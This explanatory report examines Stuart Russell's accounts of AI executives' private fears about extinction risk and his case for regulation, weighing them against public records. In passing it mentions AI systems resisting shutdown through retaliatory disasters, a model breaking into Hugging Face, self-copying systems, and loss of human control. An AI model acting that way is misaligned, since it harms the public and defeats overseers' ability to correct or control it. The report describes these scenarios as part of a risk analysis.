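# Stuart Russell's accounts of what AI company leaders say privately about catastrophic risk

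## Who Stuart Russell is and what AI company leaders have said in public

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the best-known academic critics of how companies are developing artificial intelligence. Since late 2025 he has repeatedly said that the heads of leading AI companies fear what they are building and feel unable to stop. In the best-known account, a chief executive whom Russell will not name told him that governments will act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Outsiders cannot check these private conversations directly, but the same leaders have also spoken publicly about the danger. Readers can use those public statements to judge how much the private remarks add and how closely Russell keeps to people's words when he repeats them.

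### Russell's standing and access

Russell and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook used at more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries. Many people now building AI systems presumably learned the field from it. In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which studies how to build machines that remain unsure what humans want and therefore defer to them. He is also the founding president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and he has advised governments and international bodies, including the US Senate and the World Economic Forum. He was the first guest when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, began a series of talks in Paris ahead of the 2025 AI Action Summit (Bello, 2024, *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1*).

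So it is unsurprising that company leaders talk to him. In December 2025, he said in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, "I have a lot of conversations with a lot of people," as quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He does not work for Google or OpenAI, but he is not neutral, because he sits on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board and has argued for strict regulation for years.

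The fear Russell reports concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every relevant respect. He worries about it himself because humans have power over the world through their intelligence, and nobody has shown how they would keep power over systems more intelligent than themselves. Extinction risk is the probability that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. People in the field often talk instead of "p(doom)", a looser term that can mean the probability of extinction, of a permanent loss of human control or of some other very bad outcome. People who give a figure often don't say what period it covers or whether it assumes that AGI arrives.

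Russell says people would build something they thought might kill everyone because their companies are in a race, and each company believes that slowing down alone would only give its rivals the lead. In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), a talk to AI safety researchers, he estimated that AGI would have a cash value of at least about 15 quadrillion dollars and compared it to a magnet in the future that pulls harder as the companies get closer. On this account, an executive can sincerely dread the outcome and still carry on, because one company's withdrawal would barely change the danger.

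### Public statements, private accounts and inferences

Russell often combines claims that rest on different kinds of evidence. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said he believed that each of the main AI companies' chief executives "wants to disarm", but that none can do so unilaterally because investors would fire them. He said that some had said so in public and some had told him privately. According to Courthouse News, he added that even Altman had said on the record that AI could lead to human extinction.

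The remark about Altman concerns his public statements, so anyone can check it. In a 2015 blog post, months before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This report uses "on-record estimate" for any figure or statement about AI risk that a leader has publicly made under their own name.

Russell says some executives told him they wanted to disarm. This is a private account, meaning his report of something a leader said to him in conversation. Its value as evidence depends on Russell's memory and accuracy, and on whether the executives meant what they said.

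Russell inferred that *each* of the leaders wants to disarm, but the evidence he offered covered only "some" of them. He introduced the claim with "I believe", and Fortune (2026) kept those words when it covered his remarks. They are easy to omit in retelling, and omitting them makes his inference look like a report.

AI company leaders may also later say in public what they first said in private. In 2026, Russell said in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both said that year that they wanted to stop.

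### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

The firmest item on the public record is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published it on 30 May 2023. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who head three frontier companies (those developing the most capable models), all signed it. So did Russell, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, and Google DeepMind's chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, did not sign, and neither did Musk, who publicly launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

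Some critics suspected that the motive was public relations or an attempt to steer regulation in the companies' favor. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru objected to hearing this warning from people who had invested billions in the same companies. The sentence also commits its signers to little, since it gives no probability or date and doesn't mention a race or a wish to stop.

Still, the public has known since May 2023 that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind regard extinction as a real possibility. Russell's later reports of their private views are therefore news only if they add something to this, such as a wish to stop or a belief that governments will not act in time.

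Company leaders' later public remarks varied in how much they stressed risk, even within Google and its AI lab. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) collects examples. Hassabis said that AGI was only a "handful of years away" and called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, said AI can and should be regulated. Pichai told the 2025 summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out.

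### Where the percentages come from

By the end of 2025, the leaders' views were mostly being repeated as numbers. A Times interview with Russell that December, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI* (2025), gave 25 percent for Amodei, 10 percent for Pichai and 20 percent for Musk, but the figures appear in the reporter's narration, not in quotes from Russell. A machine-generated summary by Summify of Russell's appearance on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* the same month lists an extinction risk of "up to 25%" for Amodei and 30 percent for Musk, but doesn't make clear whether Russell or the host supplied the figures. Some of these numbers are much better supported than others.

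Amodei gave the figure attributed to him himself. In September 2025, at a Washington event hosted by the news site Axios, an interviewer asked him for his p(doom), which Axios explained to its readers as the probability that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent and the chance that they go really, really well at 75, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). His answer was broader than the question, since a lasting AI-backed dictatorship would presumably count as things going really badly but would leave people alive. In a 2023 podcast interview, he had given a range of 10 to 25 percent for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, which is also broader than extinction. That range may be where the "up to" comes from.

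The 10 percent figure attributed to Pichai looks like a mistake. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, from June 2025, Fridman says that his own p(doom) is about 10 percent and asks for Pichai's. Pichai never gives a number. He argues that the danger partly corrects itself, because if p(doom) were really high, all of humanity would at some point unite to bring it down. He says this makes him optimistic, although "the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

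Even the wording of that phrase is uncertain. The transcript prints the remark twice, and the version in the highlight at the top, "that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high", means nearly the opposite. Axios put an ellipsis at this point when it quoted the remark. The version in the body of the interview fits the rest of Pichai's sentence better, since he goes on to say that he nonetheless has faith in humanity "rising up to meet that moment". Neither version includes a number, so unless Pichai gave one elsewhere, someone has attributed the host's estimate to him.

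Musk has given figures more than once, but not always for the same outcome. In October 2024 he told an investment conference in Riyadh that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "goes bad", which could mean many things. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported the remark in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, alongside the billions Musk was then raising for xAI. In early 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked him about the annihilation of humanity, and Musk answered "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent", within five to ten years, as Reilly reported in The Spectator. The top of that range is a source for the 20 percent figure for extinction, but no statement by Musk with the 30 percent figure has surfaced.

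Hassabis and Altman have not given percentages. In 2024, Hassabis treated the risk as above zero and worth researching very carefully, and in 2025, Altman described it as big enough to take seriously. For comparison, AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power within a hundred years. Amodei's 25 percent is well above both, though he was answering a vaguer question.

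Russell's paraphrases leave out most of these differences. In his December 2025 testimony he credited a 25 percent estimate to the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, and then said of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and of Amodei, Pichai and Hassabis, that "they're all in this range". That is fair for Amodei, but Pichai and Hassabis had published no number. In another example from 2025, reproduced on the page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* of the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Russell writes that even the competing chief executives "have stated" that the winner would run a significant risk of wiping out humanity. The 2023 statement mentions extinction without a probability, and Amodei's probability is for something broader than extinction. Musk's reply to Cruz comes closest to what Russell describes, but it is a statement by one executive.

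Russell did tell the lawyers that he could not say where such estimates come from. He was comparing them with an acceptable-risk threshold, the highest yearly probability of a harm that a regulator would tolerate, which he put at about 1 in 100 million for extinction. Both 10 percent and 2 percent are far above that, so his argument doesn't depend on which figure Pichai believes. The difference matters more for judging Russell as a witness. Readers can check his account of public remarks against the source and find that he has rounded up, but his paraphrase of a private conversation is usually the only version available. His fault in the public cases is modest but consistent. He turns several leaders' vaguer or differing statements into one shared and more alarming view.

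### What Russell said in 2023 and 2024

In those years Russell based his arguments mostly on what companies had said and done publicly. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He said on a World Economic Forum podcast that he signed because governments move slowly and regulation needed time to catch up, and he cited public statements by Altman and OpenAI in support.

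On 25 July 2023 Russell testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, with Amodei and Bengio as the other witnesses. Amodei, the head of a frontier AI company, warned the senators that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. He said this in public, so the evidence for it does not depend on Russell's account. Russell asked for binding rules, including a mandatory off switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers.

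Russell took a similar approach in his written statement for a Senate forum on AI risk that December. He cited the public statement that industry leaders had signed in May to show that the industry itself saw the danger, and he quoted no private remark by a chief executive. If he already had such remarks, this was an obvious place to use them, although confidentiality could explain why he did not.

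In 2023 and 2024, Russell described AI companies as resisting regulation. Fortune (2023) reported that he blamed Big Tech's influence for the slow pace of regulation at the CogX festival in London in September 2023. In the July 2024 talk, he complained of the industry's "extreme reluctance to accept any regulation that has any teeth" and of what looked like a successful effort to remove safety as a topic from the international summits that had begun at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He cited an open letter in which former OpenAI employees described a reckless race for dominance as evidence of trouble inside the company, but he gave no account of what executives said privately. In his later stories, executives wish that somebody would regulate all the companies. Both descriptions can be true, since a company may fight a rule that binds it while its chief executive would welcome one that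 also bound every rival, but Russell was not yet saying that executives would welcome such a rule.

Russell's earliest firmly dated account of what a company leader said privately is in his testimony of 2 December 2025. No account from 2023 or 2024 is known. In the testimony, he named Hassabis and said he had voiced "very, very similar concerns" to Russell's own about a race from which the companies could not withdraw. The testimony became public later, through the court case. The unnamed chief executive's remark about Chernobyl appeared in the Times in December 2025, about two and a half years after Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a warning about extinction.

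## What Russell says company leaders told him in private

### The Chernobyl remark

Russell told the Chernobyl story at most length on the entrepreneur Steven Bartlett's interview podcast, The Diary of a CEO. In the episode *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (4 December 2025), Bartlett asked him about a conversation with someone who thought people would need a catastrophe to wake them up. Bartlett evidently knew the story already, so Russell had probably told it before.

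Russell said the head of a leading AI company sees two possibilities, a disaster on the scale of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident or a much worse one in which "we just lose control altogether". The executive thinks the smaller disaster would push governments to regulate. Nothing else seems likely to, because he has "talked to the governments and they won't do it". He therefore considers a Chernobyl-scale disaster the "best case scenario".

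Russell put more emphasis on the race between companies in the version he gave the Times that month. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Whitworth quotes Russell as saying that the executive thinks no company can pull out of the arms race and only a government can end it, by insisting on effective regulation. The executive doesn't expect that to happen "unless there's a Chernobyl-scale disaster", and thinks something like it is "the best we can hope for". Russell added that it would not be pleasant, but that without regulation a much bigger disaster was coming, which Whitworth explains as the end of humanity. Russell also said that the executive worries about the Chernobyl-scale event, but that company heads who tried to slow down would "just get replaced". He would not say who the executive was.

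In February 2026 Russell gave a much shorter version in New Delhi, at a summit run by the Indian broadcaster NDTV. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he said one chief executive had found the scenarios "so grim" that he considered a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl the best case, since it would push governments into regulating. He told the story again that summer on the Futurology podcast, where, Noema reported, he said the alternative was that governments would stay out and "a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe" would come later.

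These four versions, spread over about eight months, agree that one unnamed chief executive thinks governments will regulate only after a disaster, and that he calls that disaster the best case. They differ mostly in the details Russell adds. He mentioned only on Bartlett's podcast that the executive had already approached governments. Only the Times version includes the executive's fear of the smaller disaster. In that version, the race is also part of what the executive said, whereas Russell described it to Bartlett as something company leaders feel in general. The versions don't contradict each other, and their differences are roughly what one would expect from someone telling a true story at different lengths or repeating a polished anecdote. Russell doesn't date the conversation in any of the four.

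The executive's opinion is harder to separate from Russell's. Russell told Bartlett that the executive sees two possibilities, "as do I", and the line about losing control altogether could be either man's view. Noema's article ends with the hope that Russell is wrong that only a disaster can save us, which attributes the executive's view to Russell. But Russell seems less resigned than the executive. On Bartlett's podcast, he urged listeners to contact their political representatives, said he thought governments would listen, and described himself as more optimistic than he had been that February.

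### Why "best case" is not a wish

In Russell's account, the head of an AI company calls a deadly accident the best case because he has given up on governments regulating AI before anything terrible happens. He thinks that either a limited disaster will frighten governments into regulating, or they will never act in time and humanity will lose control for good. He can consider the disaster the better of these two outcomes without wanting it.

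On this reading, the executive would much prefer regulation tomorrow. Russell says the executive had already talked to governments, which supports that interpretation, but he doesn't say what the executive asked them for.

Russell's versions all leave out a fourth future, in which governments never regulate but things still turn out well, because the companies learn to control their systems or because AGI takes much longer than they expect. Leaders' on-record estimates leave plenty of room for this. Amodei, for instance, put the chance of things going really, really well at 75 percent. An executive who truly saw only two possibilities would be far gloomier, and it would be hard to understand why he kept building, even in a race. The executive in Russell's account may have been talking only about how regulation could come about, or Russell may have dropped a qualification in the retelling.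 In either case, "the best we can hope for" would overstate how hopeless the executive thinks the situation is.

### What would count as a Chernobyl-scale disaster

Bartlett at first took the remark to be about a nuclear accident, and Russell corrected him. He said that someone might misuse an AI system to engineer a pandemic, or that a system might itself crash the financial system or communications. He gave the Times a longer list:

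- coordinated trades that attack financial markets and set off a worldwide recession
- cyberattacks that knock out communications around the world
- a war or civil conflict that starts because AI has influenced people's opinions
- a small engineered pandemic

These examples are Russell's own. He has not said whether the executive had a specific kind of disaster in mind.

The harm in Russell's examples also varies widely. He told the Times that each could cause thousands or millions of deaths, directly or through economic collapse, and cost from several hundred billion dollars to trillions. On the podcast he said Chernobyl had killed perhaps tens of thousands of people indirectly and cost more than a trillion dollars. By his figures, the worst "Chernobyl-scale" disaster could kill around a hundred times as many people as Chernobyl did. The executive's remark is easier to accept if one imagines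 a disaster at the lower end of Russell's range.

Russell also told the Times that AI systems might cause such a disaster themselves, as a "retaliatory warning" to humans who tried to shut them down. This fits the executive's argument poorly, because the smaller disaster is supposed to come early enough for governments to step in before humans lose control, and systems that could punish people for trying to switch them off would already be partly out of control. Human misuse of AI is a better example, because governments could respond to it while they still controlled the systems.

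### Leaders who say they wish they could stop

Russell says the executive in the Chernobyl story is not alone. He told NDTV that "pretty much all the leading CEOs" had admitted an enormous risk to humanity and that in private they will say, "I wish I could stop". Russell attributes that last remark to the group, so it is probably his summary of several conversations. The same month, he told the news agency AFP that he believed the chief executive of each of the main companies "wants to disarm".

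Russell gives the same reason each time for why company leaders carry on. He told Bartlett that investors want AGI and the profits from it, so they would replace a chief executive who left the race. On the Futurology podcast, he imagined himself as a chief executive who refused to release the next system until his company knew how to control it. He said the company would go out of business, the investors would fire him, and "no good would come of it".

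In that interview Russell also said, more exactly, that Amodei and Hassabis think the companies have to stop but will do so only if everyone else agrees to stop as well. That is a weaker commitment than "I wish I could stop" suggests. An executive can favor a halt that binds every rival and still want to win until there is one. Executives also risk little by saying this while a general halt looks unlikely.

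It is unclear how many leaders Russell can speak for. On Bartlett's podcast he limited his claim to "all the ones I've spoken to" and said he had not spoken to Altman about this. He told the Times the same month that he had not talked to Musk for years. His private evidence therefore did not cover the heads of two of the best-known AI companies. Two months later he told NDTV that he had heard similar things in private from "the other CEOs", meaning those other than Amodei. That claim was too broad unless he had talked to Altman and Musk in the meantime. He was more careful with AFP, where he qualified his claim with "I believe".

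The two February interviews also differ on how many leaders have publicly said they want to stop, which anyone can check. Russell told NDTV that Amodei was "the one person" who had. In the AFP story carried by Courthouse News, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he said that "some of them" had said it in public. He may have been counting different things, since the AFP story goes straight on to Altman's public warning about extinction, which is not a wish to stop. Or he may have been speaking loosely. By the summer he was naming both Amodei and Hassabis.

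The wish has since become much more public. Berkowitz (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on a Saturday in September 2026. This makes it more plausible that some of their leaders had said something similar in private, though it can't confirm any particular conversation.

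Russell has been less consistent about how frightened the leaders are. In December 2025, Bartlett asked him whether there was a moment when he realized that chief executives knew about the risk of extinction. Russell cited the statement that several of them had signed in May 2023, rather than a private conversation, and then said, "But I don't think they feel it in their gut." He contrasted them with someone who had watched the first nuclear explosion, who would probably have become a pacifist. The following summer, he said on the Futurology podcast that he thought the leaders were "really quite terrified".

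The leaders' mood may well have changed between the podcast and the later interview. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Noema presented the interview as a response to that event. But Whitworth's article, from the same month as Bartlett's podcast, already describes the unnamed executive as frightened of a machine running amok. That executive may have been more alarmed than his peers, or Russell's description of the leaders' feelings may depend partly on the point he is making. In the podcast he was explaining why they don't act, and in the later interview he was explaining why they can't.

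Retellings of Russell's accounts can also present public estimates as private ones. On Bartlett's podcast, Russell said that Amodei puts the risk of extinction at 25 percent and Musk puts it at 30 percent, and he presented these as public estimates. A summary attached to a transcript of the episode describes them as risks that chief executives "privately acknowledge".

### What Russell testified about Demis Hassabis

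Russell has named the speaker in one account of a private remark. He gave that account as an expert witness, in pre-trial testimony in Musk's suit against OpenAI, two days before Bartlett's podcast came out. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* reports that his role at the later trial was to describe the pressure that builds when companies or countries think the first to reach AGI may gain a decisive advantage. He was not there to assess OpenAI's internal safety policies.

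In the passage PC Gamer quotes, Russell said that none of the many people he talks to had contradicted his view of the race. He gave the example of Hassabis, who he said had voiced concerns very similar to his own about a race the companies "couldn't pull out of".

This account carries more weight than the others because Hassabis can dispute it and because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. It is also the mildest, since in the quoted passage Hassabis does not predict a disaster, say he wishes he could stop, or give a numerical estimate of the risk. Russell paraphrases Hassabis and says his view is similar to Russell's own, so it is unclear how much they agree on. Hassabis could agree that no company can leave the race and still think extinction is much less likely than Russell does.

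Neither the testimony nor any of the four versions of the Chernobyl story identifies Hassabis as the executive who made that remark. Both accounts involve a race that no company can leave, but Russell says all the leaders he has spoken to feel trapped in it, so the similarity doesn't indicate that the executive was Hassabis. The phrase "one of the leading AI companies" could also describe quite a few firms.

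### What company staff say

Some of the private remarks Russell reports come from employees below the leadership. They mostly concern the control problem, which is how humans could keep power over AI systems more capable than themselves. On the Futurology podcast, he said that "all the people in the company" admit they have no solution. He added that they also admit they are not really working on one, because they have to release the next version before their competitors do. He did not say which company or how many people had told him this.

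He also said that most of the people he talks to think the world has already passed a less visible turning point. It comes when the time left before AI systems can escape human control is shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. After that, the companies can avoid losing control only by slowing down or by solving the problem faster than they expect to. This is a more alarming claim than an admission that nobody has a solution yet. But "the people I talk to" may include academics and campaigners as well as company staff, and people who seek out Russell are probably more worried than most.

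The claim that staff are not really working on control can't be literally true of everyone. Russell told Bartlett that each of the companies has a safety division, and that he thinks Anthropic and Google DeepMind take safety more seriously than some others. But he complained that these divisions cannot really stop a release. He also sets a high standard for a solution. He wants developers to show mathematically that a system will act in people's interests, much as nuclear operators have to calculate the chance of a meltdown. An employee who tests models for dangerous behavior could honestly tell him that nobody at the company is close to meeting that standard.

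Some staff have raised concerns publicly. *Experts are warning*, from the AI news site AInauten, summarizes an article by Russell about an open letter that 1,367 researchers and engineers signed, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The letter makes it hard to dismiss worry inside the companies as Russell's invention, but it doesn't show that anyone told him the control problem is unsolved.

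Russell's account of how the companies answered one of his proposals suggests some caution about his quotations. He wants a rule requiring developers to prove that their systems meet an acceptable-risk threshold for extinction or loss of control. He told Bartlett that the companies reply that "we don't know how to do that", and that there can therefore be no such rule. He added, "Literally, they are saying humanity has no right to protect itself from us." By his own account, this was the conclusion he drew from their answer, not literally what they said. Listeners could see the difference because he gave the answer first, but for "I wish I could stop" they have only his version of what the leaders said.

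## How Russell argues from the leaders' fears to regulation

Russell repeats the leaders' fears because he wants governments to act on them. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. The people building AI put the risk of extinction far above any level a regulator would accept.
2. No company can stop on its own.
3. The public has not agreed to take the risk.
4. Governments must therefore make developers prove that a system is safe before they release it.

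The private accounts bear mainly on the claim that no company can stop alone.

### How much risk is too much

Russell told Whitworth that if one in ten million is an acceptable yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". In the testimony that PC Gamer quotes, he said the risk should be no higher than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth about once every 100 million years, so both comparisons lead to about the same threshold.

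The leaders estimate a total risk, while Russell's threshold is for a single year, so comparing them requires a guess about how many years the risk covers. A 10 percent risk spread over ten years is about 1 percent a year, which is a million times the threshold of one in 100 million. Spread over a century, it is about 0.1 percent a year, or 100,000 times the threshold. These two multiples match Russell's range. If most of the danger falls in the few years around the arrival of AGI, the risk in those years would be higher than an even spread suggests.

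His meltdown figure is stricter than the one US regulators use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for severe damage to a reactor core is one in 10,000 per reactor per year. Russell treats extinction as 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown, so applying his factor to that benchmark gives a threshold between one in 100,000 and one in a million. A yearly risk of 1 percent would still be 1,000 to 10,000 times too high, so his conclusion holds under a much looser baseline, although his own baseline inflates the multiple.

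A more serious objection is that the estimates are guesses. Russell testified that he couldn't say where the widely quoted ones come from, and he called it "the right question" whether any scientifically reliable method could produce such a percentage. He said that estimating the risk is very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the figures therefore can't be a basis for policy. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts, but AI extinction has no comparable past cases and no theory from which to calculate the risk. In a months-long forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts gave a median extinction risk of 3 percent by 2100, while people with strong forecasting records gave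 0.38 percent. Few of them changed their minds after arguing with each other.

Even Amodei, who gave the best-documented figure, has since rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a "fixed, random probability of disaster". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

Russell's argument needs much less than the leaders' figures, however. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a group of skeptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1 percent, against 25 percent for a group of concerned experts. If one spreads each estimate evenly over its period, even the skeptics' figure is far above Russell's threshold:

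| Estimate | Total risk | Period | Rough yearly risk | Multiple of one in 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked example, short period | 10% | 10 years | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| Worked example, long period | 10% | 100 years | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 3% | to 2100 | 0.04% | 40,000 |
| Skilled forecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.38% | to 2100 | 0.005% | 5,000 |
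| Skeptics in the study Lohn cites | 0.1% | to 2100 | 0.0013% | 1,300 |

The total risk over a century would have to be below about one in a million to stay within the threshold. Someone who dismisses all these numbers as guesses still needs a reason to think the risk is that low.

Lohn distinguishes Belief, the strength of the evidence that something will happen, from Plausibility, which is 100 percent minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. An expert who gives a 25 percent chance may have solid evidence on both sides or almost none. With almost none, Belief could be 0.1 percent and Plausibility 99.7 percent. Russell's argument requires only high Plausibility, because under his rule the developer has to supply evidence of safety, and a lack of evidence counts against release.

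The disagreement is then about who should bear the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they point out that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. The leaders' fears help Russell most here because, unlike an alien invasion, AI is being built by people who have themselves said that it might kill everyone. Their statements don't show how large the risk is, but they are a good reason to ask these people for evidence before asking their critics.

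### Whether a company can stop

Noema describes the leaders' position, as Russell sees it, as a prisoner's dilemma. In this standard problem from game theory, each player does better by defecting whatever the other one does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table gives invented payoffs for two companies, with higher numbers better:

| | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
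| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If company B pauses, company A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. A therefore races either way, and so does B, by the same reasoning. Both get 2, when they would have got 3 if both had paused. A regulator could change this by imposing a penalty of 2 on any company that races. A would then get 2 by racing if B pauses and 0 if B races, which is less than the 3 or 1 it would get by pausing. Russell thinks leaders who say they would stop if everyone did are "signaling to the government" that it should step in. According to eWeek, a December 2025 RAND report also modeled the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the incentives favor acceleration until the players have some way to coordinate.

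But the leaders are in this dilemma only if each would rather race alone than have everyone pause. A leader who fears that racing will kill everyone, himself included, might prefer that everyone pause. If A's payoff for racing while B pauses falls from 4 to 2, and B's does likewise, each company will pause as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Inspections might then be enough without penalties. So if the leaders are as frightened as Russell says, they may need less regulation than he proposes. The penalties would be for companies whose leaders are less frightened, since even one such company could restart the race.

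A leader who says "I can't stop" may also be making an excuse for choosing to continue. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that he thinks companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is hard to reconcile with wanting to stop but being unable to, because Amodei doesn't want to stop under present conditions, and his promise to stop under others assumes that he could.

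He has also slowed down a little without waiting for his rivals. In the same essay he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour. These steps show that a company that "can't stop" still has some room to slow down, though they are too small to show whether investors would tolerate a halt of several years.

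Russell can concede most of this objection. It weakens his portrayal of the executives as reluctant more than his case for regulation, which holds whether they are unable or unwilling to stop. If they are unwilling, outside control is even more necessary.

China is a bigger problem for the policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that not building AI may place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. A US law would bind only companies within its reach. Russell told Whitworth that this worry rests on a false story that China doesn't regulate AI, and that developers there have to submit their systems to rigorous government testing. But China's 2023 rules for chatbots are mostly about the content they produce, so they don't show that Beijing would accept limits on capability. Russell's better argument is that no state wants to lose control of its own AI, so an agreement should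 be possible. Lifland thinks one is probably necessary, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years and the US lead over China is much shorter.

### Who agreed to take the risk

Russell's strongest language is about consent. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" and called this "a total dereliction of duty" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a 17 percent chance of death, which is in the range of the figures he often quotes. Players of Russian roulette risk their own lives, but Russell objects that the companies are risking everyone else's "without asking us", as he told Whitworth.

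In October 2025 Russell signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until developers can do it safely. Altman and Amodei did not sign. Russell said in January 2026 that he didn't mean it as a permanent ban. He thinks AGI should wait until developers can show how to make it safe in a way that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. He seems to use "consent" to mean something like public acceptance, not a veto for every individual.

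Russell's phrase "dereliction of duty" implies that no government may accept catastrophic risk from AI on behalf of its citizens. One could object that elected governments accept risks for the public all the time, and that the US government has chosen to regulate AI lightly. It is harder to see how the US government could accept this risk for people in India or Brazil.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects the roulette comparison. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In his simplest model, people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the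 chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If a successful launch gives people only 60 more years, the limit falls to 33 percent. Both limits are far higher than one in 100 million a year.

That result depends on counting only people who are already alive, and on assuming that the only options are to launch now or never. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the danger, a delay is often best in his model if the initial risk is high, but usually a delay of less than ten years. He and Russell could therefore both support a pause but disagree sharply about when to end it.

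Surgery also normally requires the patient's agreement. A reader replying to Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on LessWrong objected that his analysis lets a social planner decide when to operate, and that people care about things a count of life-years omits, such as their children's happiness or the survival of the world. People's interests differ even by Bostrom's measure, since a dying person has much less to lose from a failed launch than a healthy teenager. Bostrom shows that a person could reasonably accept a high risk, but not that a company may accept it for everybody.

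### What developers would have to prove

In December 2023 Russell asked the Senate to put the burden of proof on developers, as governments do for nuclear power, aviation and medicines. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) conceded that "safe" was too vague for a law. He proposed starting with red lines, meaning specific behaviors that a developer must prove its system will not exhibit. His examples were copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information and defaming real people. In January 2026 he added impersonating a human and advising terrorists on biological weapons.

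Russell proposed that regulators take a system off the market if it crossed a red line. He also suggested a fine of 10 percent of the developer's annual revenue, which he said "puts the existential risk on the company" (quoted in Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*). Models that anyone can download are harder to recall. For these, Russell wanted every copy to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. But he says in his own statement that users can trivially remove the safeguards from such models, and presumably they could remove the shutdown code too. That may be why he favors enforcement in hardware. He told Whitworth that the most promising option is chips that check whether software is safe to run, though they would be hard to build.

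Taylor's article on the CogX festival includes several objections. The NATO official David van Weel said that rules based on today's AI would be obsolete within two years. Alex Younger, a former head of MI6, feared that heavy regulation would leave the West dependent on China. The startup founder Roeland Decorte said that regulators will never have the expertise to know what is inside an algorithm. Red lines restrict what a system does, regardless of how it works inside, and the developer has to produce the proof. This partly answers van Weel and Decorte, though someone at the regulator still has to judge that proof.

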